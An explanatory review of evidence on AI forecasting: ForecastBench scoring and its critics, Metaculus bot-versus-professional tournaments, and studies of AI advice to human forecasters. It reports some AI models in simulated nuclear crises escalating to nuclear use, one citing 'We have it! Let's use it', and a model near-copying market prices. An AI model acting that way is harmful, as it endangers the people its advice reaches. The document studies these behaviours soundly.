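Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote, mistakenly, that the index was strictly proper, as the Brier score is. On a single question, the index is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and the example of the die showed that this rule rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the error after a reader noticed it. The correction doesn't affect the rankings, because the square root comes after the averaging, so a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

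The index can also change when nobody's forecasts have changed. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their lead over the market was still 0.0173. The drop came from the second step of the calculation, because the market's average score had risen from about 0.056 to 0.077 as the pool of resolved questions became harder.

This affects every forecaster on the board equally, so it doesn't explain how Cassi overtook the superforecasters, but it does distort percentage comparisons between forecasters' errors. In April, Good Judgment converted the superforecasters' lead on market questions into Brier scores of 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's average, the same lead would make the AI's error only a third larger.

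The method also assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If prices have become more accurate, perhaps because traders now use AI, recent systems have faced a harder test than the superforecasters did. Forecasters also tend to do better relative to the market on questions where market prices imply an uncertain outcome, but when Dominus corrected for this, the superforecasters' lead changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

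Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them. As a simplified example, if a model scores 0.15 on one round and 0.20 on a later round, the later questions were probably about 0.05 harder, and the institute adjusts newer systems' scores to account for that. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so their scores could be compared only through a chain of other models.

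That chain could favor newer systems. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so it may do worse on later questions even if those questions are no harder. The calculation would then overestimate the later questions' difficulty and overrate newer systems. The institute limits the problem by leaving out models more than a year past their training cutoff, but a model's knowledge also ages within that year.

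### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment published its reply, *Not So Fast*, later in July. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, so it would lose business if clients believed AI was just as good. It grew out of a research project run by Philip Tetlock, who is also one of ForecastBench's creators. The company's main complaint was that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from 2024, which the institute had acknowledged. Today's superforecasters might do better than those of 2024, if only because they can use today's AI. A fixed baseline can still reasonably test whether AI has reached the level of skilled people in 2024, but it can't show whether AI or superforecasters would forecast better now.

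AI teams also know what the dataset questions are like and can design their systems for them, while the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time.

Good Judgment's second objection was that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". "Largely alone" is somewhat overstated, since they could discuss the questions for about half of the exercise. But the company says it normally puts at least 16 superforecasters on a question, twice the benchmark's average, and lets them revise their forecasts as news arrives. In the benchmark, neither the superforecasters nor the AI systems could revise their forecasts after the deadline. Teamwork helped considerably in the Good Judgment Project's experiments, so the benchmark probably understates what superforecasters can do.

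The third objection was that decision-makers would never ask many of these questions. The institute's own examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment regards these as effectively dataset questions, because sports databases and climate records settle them. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the websites' users already considered the answer nearly certain. Using future questions prevents leakage, but it doesn't solve the other problem Paleka and colleagues raised, which is that results can fail to carry over to real forecasting.

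Good Judgment also cited a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. It says that an AI system only matched the market in this test and gave market prices as a reason for at least two of its forecasts, whereas superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. But nearly everyone expected the cut, and the extra eight points of confidence only improve the Brier score from 0.0064 to 0. The Federal Reserve also makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, so it takes a long time to tell skill from luck.

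A later comparison has the same problem. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races from the day before the midterm elections. Superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket's prices scored 0.101, where lower is better. Good Judgment calculated these scores on the assumption that the Democrat would win in Alaska, where the result was still unknown. It calculated that a Republican win there would raise the superforecasters' score to 0.108, so one race could change their score by more than the gap between them and Polymarket. The comparison also included no AI system, so it can't show whether superforecasters are still ahead of AI.

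### Copying the market price

Good Judgment's remaining objection was that the best AI systems might be copying market prices, which scores well but shows very little about a system's own ability. Bastani and colleagues had found GPT-4.5 doing something close to this in 2025. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

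The superforecasters had the prices too. One of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. A fairer test of any forecaster, human or AI, is therefore how much it improves on the price, and Dominus worked out what copying alone would score. The displayed price is ten days older than the one the benchmark uses to measure difficulty, and it scores worse by about 0.0076. On the August figures, that gives:

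| Forecast on market questions | Brier score compared with the due-date price | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Price on the day forecasts were due | 0 | 72.3 |
| Displayed price, ten days older | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

The institute's own test models, which have no search tools, typically scored 51.5 when they were not shown the price, hardly better than always answering 50%. When they were shown it, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored higher by copying the price exactly.

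Cassi's system checks its forecasts against market prices, but copying can't fully explain its score, which is well above what it would get by copying even the newer price. It might do better by finding the same event on a busier market, or by noticing news that one website's users had missed. Either would be useful to someone who wants an accurate probability, though only noticing missed news is much like what a superforecaster does.

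Dominus found that 442 of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after correction for multiple tests. The institute's published method supports the main parts of this analysis. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions and that the displayed price is about ten days old. The index formula matches the one Kučinskas and colleagues give, and the calculation reproduces the superforecasters' published score.

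But Dominus describes one result misleadingly. The post opens by saying that the 442 entries did worse than the price they were given, while the test compares them with the price on the day forecasts were due, which is more accurate and wasn't given to anyone by the benchmark. A simple count fits the claim better. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 (75%) scored no higher than they would have by copying the price they were given, though this count makes no allowance for luck. Most of these entries are much weaker than Cassi, so their failure to beat the market has little bearing on whether the best systems have reached parity.

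Of all the entries, Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to showing a real advantage over the market. When each is tested alone, without the correction, the p-values are 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that testing them this way is fair because others had singled them out weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom Karger and colleagues chose as the human standard before any of the questions resolved. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for doing well on largely the same questions.

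## The Metaculus tournaments between bots and professional forecasters

Metaculus gives AI forecasters and skilled people the same questions at about the same time, whereas ForecastBench has to compare AI forecasts from 2026 with human forecasts from 2024. Metaculus began with quarterly tournaments in July 2024 and now holds three a year. It has called the series FutureEval since February 2026. The humans won clearly in the first half of 2025. They also finished ahead in spring and summer 2026, but by so little that luck could easily explain it.

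### How the contest works

Developers enter bots, automated forecasters that take each question from the website and submit a forecast. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed in spring 2026. Outside developers ran 111 of them, competing for a share of $50,000 in prizes, and Metaculus ran the rest. Companies such as Mantic, Cassi and Preseen took part, but seven of the ten highest-placed developers were hobbyists. Entering can cost very little, because Metaculus (2026) helps developers pay for models with donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

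People at Metaculus write the questions by hand. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the US government would be treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026 (it was). Others require a number, such as the average price of gasoline in April, or a choice from a list. In spring, a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed an hour and a half later.

Ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. Metaculus chooses these Pros for their accuracy on the site and for explaining their forecasts clearly. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days, so they may have had slightly fresher news. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. Pros also use language models, as Metaculus acknowledges in *AI forecasting in 2026*, so the contest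 is closer to a test of whether skilled people still add anything to what AI can do alone than to a comparison of AI with unaided people.

Metaculus doesn't simply match the best-scoring bot against the Pros, because with so many bots, one of them is likely to get lucky. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* gives an example from September 2024, partway through the first tournament. A simple bot that ran on Anthropic's Claude ranked first against the Pros but only 40th among the bots. One reason was a question about whether "Rockstar" would win a music award. The bot gave this a 1% chance, the median bot forecast was 62%, and "Rockstar" won. The bot lost 383 points on the bots' leaderboard, but the question didn't affect its score against the Pros because they had not forecast on it.

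Metaculus therefore ranks the bots on the questions that the Pros don't answer, and the top ten become the bot team. On yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus pools the ten Pros' forecasts in the same way, so both sides benefit from pooling, unlike in ForecastBench.

The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

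Both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 70%. The bots score −15.4 if the event happens and +28.8 if it doesn't. If 70% was the right probability, the bots lose 2.2 points on average. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

### What live questions rule out, and what they leave out

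Live questions prevent leakage, since nobody knows the answers yet. Each tournament has new questions, so developers can't tune a bot to a fixed test. Metaculus favors questions that other sites haven't asked, which makes it harder for bots to copy a market price, although they can still look up markets on related events.

The tournaments are limited to questions that resolve soon. The spring questions opened between January and mid-April and resolved by the end of May, so each resolved less than five months after it opened. Metaculus wrote in 2024 that its method didn't address whether the best forecasters on one-year questions should be trusted on 100-year ones. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the skills that still need testing.

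Scoring a longer tournament before it ends doesn't solve the problem. Metaculus imagines 100 questions, each about an event with a 20% chance of happening within ten years. After one year, about two questions will have resolved "yes", and none can have resolved "no" because there are nine years left. Someone who said 50% to everything will therefore be ahead of someone who correctly said 20%, and will stay ahead until the tenth year. The same problem would affect any early scoring of forecasts about whether a catastrophe will happen by some distant date.

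### From a clear defeat to a near tie

The bot team has scored below zero in every comparison:

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 | 0.079 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 | 0.49 |
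| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to +6.0 | 0.935 |

(Metaculus gives a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for spring 2026, doubled here to match the two-sided figure for summer. The summer interval is an estimate from the p-value.)

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, as a geometric average, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four tournaments and in neither of the last two.

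The bots showed no clear improvement over the first year. The change between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. The series has no head-to-head score for fall 2025, so it doesn't show when in those months the bots caught up.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence that the bots and the Pros are equal. The teams' relative scores varied more from question to question in the summer, which makes the average less certain. The spring result makes a Pro lead of more than about 5 points unlikely, while the summer result is still consistent with a lead of 6. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise spring score, gives about −1, with a range of roughly −4 to +2. This estimate is rough because the bots changed between tournaments.

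A contest of this size can reliably detect only large differences. With the spring's 99 questions, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a true Pro lead of about 5 points. In the summer contest, the lead would have had to be about 9 points. A forecaster would lose roughly 5 points by saying 55% whenever the right probability was 70%. If the true gap is 1.25 points, detecting it with the same reliability would take about 1,700 questions, or nearly six years of tournaments at the current rate. Related questions increase the number needed, because forecasts on the same event, such as a disease outbreak, can all be wrong for the same reason.

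In the spring tournament, the Pros scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each team were equally likely to do better on any question. The bots nearly made up for this in the average score by winning some questions by larger margins. This may be because the Pros were usually a little more confident in the right answer and so lost more points when something surprising happened. The average matters more than the number of wins to someone who needs to avoid large mistakes.

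### Single forecasters and larger pools

The best individual humans still rank above the best individual bots, but fewer of them do than before. Wilson reports that in summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every bot and Pros took six of the top ten places. In spring, they took nine. These rankings depend more on luck than the team scores do, and even in spring, the highest-placed bot was not clearly worse than the highest-placed Pro.

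Pooling bots' forecasts helps up to a point, but a pool made up mostly of weak bots can do far worse than a few good ones. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while pools of two to ten bots scored around −2 and larger pools did worse. In summer, a pool of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

### What separated good bots from bad ones

The most convincing evidence is about the underlying model, because Metaculus tests the model directly. Metaculus's own bots share a prompt of about thirty lines, which tells the model that it is a professional forecaster at a job interview. The model gets a summary of recent news, considers what will happen if nothing changes, and describes one way the answer could be yes and one way it could be no. It usually makes five forecasts this way, and the bot pools them.

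In spring 2026, the in-house bot that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a high reasoning setting beat the other in-house bots by an average of 11.3 peer-score points per question. With the standard setting, the same model led by 4.6 points. Metaculus compared the two settings in this way for eight models, and the higher setting did better in all eight. If the setting made no difference and the results were independent, this would happen once in 256 times, but the results aren't fully independent because every bot answered the same questions.

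Earlier tournaments also suggest that the model matters a great deal. The in-house bot that used GPT-4o came fourth in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the fourth quarter, and 44th, second to last, in the first quarter of 2025. A similar bot that used the newer o1 won the first-quarter tournament. Wilson and Bash concluded that the underlying model mattered most and that the scaffold built around it added only marginal gains. However, most entrants had avoided o1 because of its cost, so the tournament couldn't show how much a good scaffold would have added to it.

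By fall 2025, 34 of 39 developers who answered a survey were using one of the most capable models, so differences in scaffolding had more chance to show. The surveys are much weaker evidence than the tests of in-house bots, because they only compare what developers say they did with how their bots scored. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* repeated the exercise in spring 2026, and most of the fall's patterns weakened or disappeared. The figures below are correlations with a bot's score, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

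| What the bot did | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Used more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Capped extreme probabilities | +0.48, among prizewinners | −0.03 |
| Calculated base rates carefully | +0.38, among prizewinners | +0.02 |
| Pooled several forecasts | 86% of prizewinners did | −0.19 |

None of the 33 features tested in the spring survey had a statistically significant relationship with the score after correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation was +0.42, for using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast. But the correlations used at most 42 bots, and with so few, a correlation below about 0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero even without the correction. Metaculus notes that the sample also overrepresented prizewinners, who had to answer the survey. They made up 62% of the respondents analyzed but only 28% of all entrants. The survey is therefore weak evidence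 about what distinguishes a competent bot from a poor one.

Other evidence, including the experiments with the AIA Forecaster, supports pooling forecasts better than these surveys do. The case for capping depends on how often a bot's most confident forecasts are wrong. A cap that turned the Claude bot's 1% for "Rockstar" into 5% would have raised its score by 161 points, but if the event hadn't happened, the cap would have lowered it by 4. Such a cap raises a bot's average score if events it gives a 1% chance happen more than about once in 40 times. Early bots probably made enough of these mistakes for a cap to help, since Metaculus found in 2024 that its own bots did very well over 90% of the time and occasionally made catastrophic errors. One gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would stop being the Democrats' vice-presidential candidate within weeks, because its news sources didn't mention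 that he was already the candidate. If newer bots make fewer such errors, capping may no longer help them.

Broader research is a more plausible explanation for the difference between bots than the spring survey alone suggests, since a second source can catch what the first missed. But Metaculus has found no search provider that is consistently better than the others. Some of the difference also comes from programming mistakes. The developer of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in spring 2026, once lost 80 points on one question because of a units error.

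### Nine months of progress

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves a bot's score about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In fall 2025, the top five bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a simple in-house bot by 5 to 11 points per question, although all of them used GPT-5. The scores of simple bots had been rising by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out. Dividing the scaffolds' advantage by that rate gives a range of about 5.5 to 12 months, with nine near the middle.

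This estimate could be too high, because the top five bots out of more than a hundred were probably lucky as well as good. It could also be out of date. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in the field told Alexander that it underestimated recent progress in scaffolding. The tournament rankings give this view some support. The best simple bot fell from second in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th that fall and 18th in spring 2026, even though the models available to it improved.

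The estimate fits the head-to-head results. In May 2026, Metaculus projected from a linear trend that simple bots would pass the Pros around June 2027. Nine months earlier would be September 2026, and by that summer neither the bots nor the Pros were clearly ahead.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament mainly for humans, though they can't win its prizes. Mantic's bot came eighth out of 549 in summer 2025, the first time a bot had reached the top ten, and fourth in the fall. Ben Wilson, who runs Metaculus's comparisons of AI and humans, urged caution about the summer result in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). That contest had only 60 questions, and most entrants were amateurs.

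Many entrants also answer only a few questions, which makes a bot's rank look better than it is. In the Spring 2026 Cup, an in-house bot that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot ranked in the lower half of that group.

Humans took first and second place in that Cup, and Preseen's AI came third. Astral Codex Ten points out that luck matters a lot over about fifty questions. On 20 August, while the Summer Cup was still running, the bot laertes led with 661 points. Two humans followed with 621 and 588, then Cassi with 557 and Mantic with 533. Bots held half of the top ten places. The fall tournament runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

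In November, Alexander cited the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans. The standings show that several bots can compete with very good human forecasters, but they are weaker evidence than the head-to-head scores because whoever leads a large field has usually been lucky.

### How one skeptic changed his mind

In 2025 Robert de Neufville doubted that language models could match the best human forecasters, and the bots' score of −20 that spring was consistent with his view. He changed his mind a year later, citing the Cup and ForecastBench, but called the tournament results more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

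He also used to think that people had an advantage in forecasting because living in the world gives them a sense of how things tend to go. He now suspects that human forecasters often rely on judgment because the full analysis would take too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

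He works with Preseen, which gives him a reason to be impressed by its agent, and these two examples don't show that extra research improved its forecasts. But he also listed the agent's weaknesses, including that it can't read some web pages and is overconfident in its own reasoning. He also published his new view on 22 August, before the best evidence for it was available. Wilson (2026) reported the spring score of −1.25 on 2 September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, and the summer score of −0.26 followed on 1 December.

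## AI advice to human forecasters and decision-makers

The 2021 proposal left decisions with human leaders, so its tools could help only if people used them well. Good Judgment also expects people to stay involved, and argues that the best approach is "Superforecasters plus AI". Experiments suggest that AI advice often improves ordinary people's forecasts, but when the AI is good, people who consult it can still do worse than the AI alone. There is much less evidence about how AI advice affects leaders in a crisis.

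### A good assistant and a deliberately poor one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, ran an early trial with 991 people recruited online. Their co-authors included Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger, who also worked on ForecastBench. In November 2023 each participant forecast six numbers for the end of the year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots:

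- The good assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models available, with instructions to behave like a superforecaster. It started from base rates, weighed the evidence on both sides and gave a range.
- The poor assistant was the same model with instructions to ignore base rates and be overconfident.
- The control group got a much weaker, older model with instructions not to forecast at all.

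When the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the poor one was further from the truth on all six questions. It predicted nearly six times as many migrants as actually arrived, while the good one was 20% too high. Yet people with the poor assistant improved just as much. Their average error was 28% lower than the control group's, compared with 24% lower for people with the good assistant, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. The errors below are on a common scale, and lower is better:

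| Question | Control | Good assistant | Poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Rubles per dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
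| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

So people probably didn't improve just by copying accurate forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. Even a bad forecast may also have given them a sense of scale. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day is better off with an estimate 46% too high than with a wild guess.

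The Bitcoin question fits the second explanation. The right answer was a very large number, and some people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The median forecast from people with the poor assistant was about 100,000 times higher than the others, which brought it closer to the truth. With six questions, one can decide which assistant looks better. Without the Bitcoin question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%, and the gap between them became statistically significant. But the researchers only tried leaving it out after seeing the results, and Bitcoin was not the only odd result, since people with the poor assistant also did better on the share index and flight questions.

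The trial also had no group working without a chatbot. It shows that a strong model that gives numbers helps more than a weak one that refuses to, but not how either compares with no AI. Schoenegger and colleagues thought the assistants probably did no harm, but their data can't rule it out.

Poor advice may harm a crowd's combined forecast more than its members' individual forecasts. Leaving out the Bitcoin question again, people with the poor assistant were individually more accurate than the control group, but the error of their median forecasts was 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for people with the good assistant. Pooling forecasts helps less when everyone uses the same poor assistant, because they tend to make the same mistakes. This result isn't firm, since the poor assistant's group had the best medians when the Bitcoin question was included. But *Human-AI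 Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI advice also helped individuals while harming the crowd.

### When the AI is better than the person

Schoenegger and colleagues warned that people might soon stop adding much to AI forecasts. They noted that a human partner could make a real difference to a chess program's play for about ten years, until around 2004, when programs became much stronger than people. Newer experiments therefore need to compare a person using an AI with the AI alone.

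Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, did this in a small pilot study in Berkeley, California. Teams of three discussed questions from Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026, and each member then gave a forecast. Some teams had no AI. Others had one of four models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it:

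| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Took the AI's answer with little reasoning of their own | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

As a group, the 42 people with AI had an error of about 0.136, barely lower than that of people without AI and more than twice that of the models alone. Only the nine who reasoned back and forth with the AI did better than the models, and they came close to the market's accuracy.

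These nine may have been better forecasters to begin with. They scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives, and somewhat higher on reasoning tests. They also worked in teams and may have shared ideas, so their results are weaker evidence than nine independent successes. The nine who checked a guess scored worse than if they had answered 50% every time, so they must have been confidently wrong quite often. Ming thinks they used the AI to strengthen their views rather than to challenge them. The study can't show that checking a guess causes bad forecasts, because nobody assigned people to do it.

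Even a perfectly rational person can have trouble benefiting from AI advice, as Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show mathematically. Someone who knows exactly how accurate the AI is, and how its errors relate to their own, can gain from any new information in its forecast. But models change constantly, and people use them for new tasks, so they rarely know this. Byun and Wilder consider someone who knows only that the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum link to the truth. If errors follow a normal distribution, this person can be sure of gaining from the AI only when:

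shared error < minimum link to the truth × share of the person's own forecasts that is noise

The shared error and the link are covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the link is at least 0.4 and half of the variation in an expert's forecasts is noise, the shared error must be below 0.2 for the expert to gain from the AI. If only a quarter of the variation is noise, the shared error must be below 0.1. An AI that makes many of the same mistakes as a forecaster can therefore help a bad forecaster but not a good one.

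Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with language models' errors on real forecasting and social science questions. The errors tended to go in the same direction, which is the difficult case. This may help explain why, as they note, studies usually don't find that people working with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone.

### Language models in simulated crises

People in these experiments had time to think, and no adversary was trying to deceive them. To study crises, researchers have mostly put language models in charge of imaginary governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each lead a country for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The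 researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

All five models escalated, often suddenly, even in games that began without a conflict. In those games, the average escalation score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. About 0.2% of its actions were nuclear attacks, while GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear escalation about 7% of the time, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

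These models are now obsolete, and some of the countries had conflicting goals from the start. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a reply to this study, reports that simple interventions greatly reduced the escalation. Rivera and colleagues also had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with more than a hundred national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices changed with the details of the scenario and could be more aggressive than the experts' choices.

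Newer models still escalate in games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game replaced its choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

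GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. If this reflects how models respond to time pressure, it is a reason to worry about the advice they would give in a crisis. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed.

Forecasts failed in some of these games too. In one, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly failed to follow through on its threats, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. US analysts made a similar mistake in 1962 when they relied on the Soviets' past caution.

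Models look far more restrained when they answer a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios written by experts in international relations. The models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, but nuclear use in less than 2%.

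Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the gap doesn't come only from using different models. Part of it arises because Payne counted every game in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so in just over a quarter of 16-turn games. To reach GPT-5.2's 64%, it would need about a 6% chance per turn. The rest may come from playing against an opponent that was also escalating, in a game that always produced a winner and a loser. A single question can't test how a model behaves under that pressure, but a game may exaggerate the pressure, since real leaders can often settle a crisis without either side winning.

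Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, and the model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the escalation prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Developers of AI forecasters can average several runs, but this doesn't work for a choice between a nuclear threat and a conventional one. A tool could at least show how often each answer came up. Consistent answers aren't necessarily cautious, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

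The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the difference may be appropriate. They had no expert answers to compare the models' answers with, partly because experts disagree so much.

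None of these results shows what a leader would do with the advice. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game that did include people, NATO defense attachés facing an imaginary Arctic crisis. But the AI played their adversary, and the aim was to test whether it could imitate a hostile state convincingly.

### Why people miss an AI's mistakes

Leaders would be safer using an unreliable AI adviser if they could tell when it was wrong. The main obstacle is automation bias, which Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes as relying too much on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) study this bias in incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defenses.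 They warn that it can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors.

Deferring to a good AI tool is often sensible, which makes the habit hard to break. Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 23 questions in every 100, and the AI will be right on 19 of them. The person soon learns that overruling the AI is usually a mistake. But someone who always defers will also accept the AI's wrong answers on the other four, which they had answered correctly themselves.

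People can also trust a machine too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) discusses research on algorithm aversion, which suggests that people become more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise. Both problems can occur at once. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people changed their answers less than the AI's predictions justified, mostly because they were too sure of their own judgment. They also made less effort when the AI was confident.

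Showing people how confident an AI is can make them less careful when it is confident but wrong. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and to give people the rest, along with its predictions. This may suit fact-checking, where there are many cases and most mistakes do limited harm, but it suits a nuclear crisis much less, because confident mistakes are the ones leaders most need to catch.

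Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people received advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

Making people think before they see the AI's answer is more promising. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways to do this, including asking people to decide first and making them wait for the advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people rated the most effective ones lowest. Ming's results suggest that an initial guess isn't enough if people then look only for confirmation.

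Training may also help. In one experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of similar members of the public. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is probably not typical of today's military.

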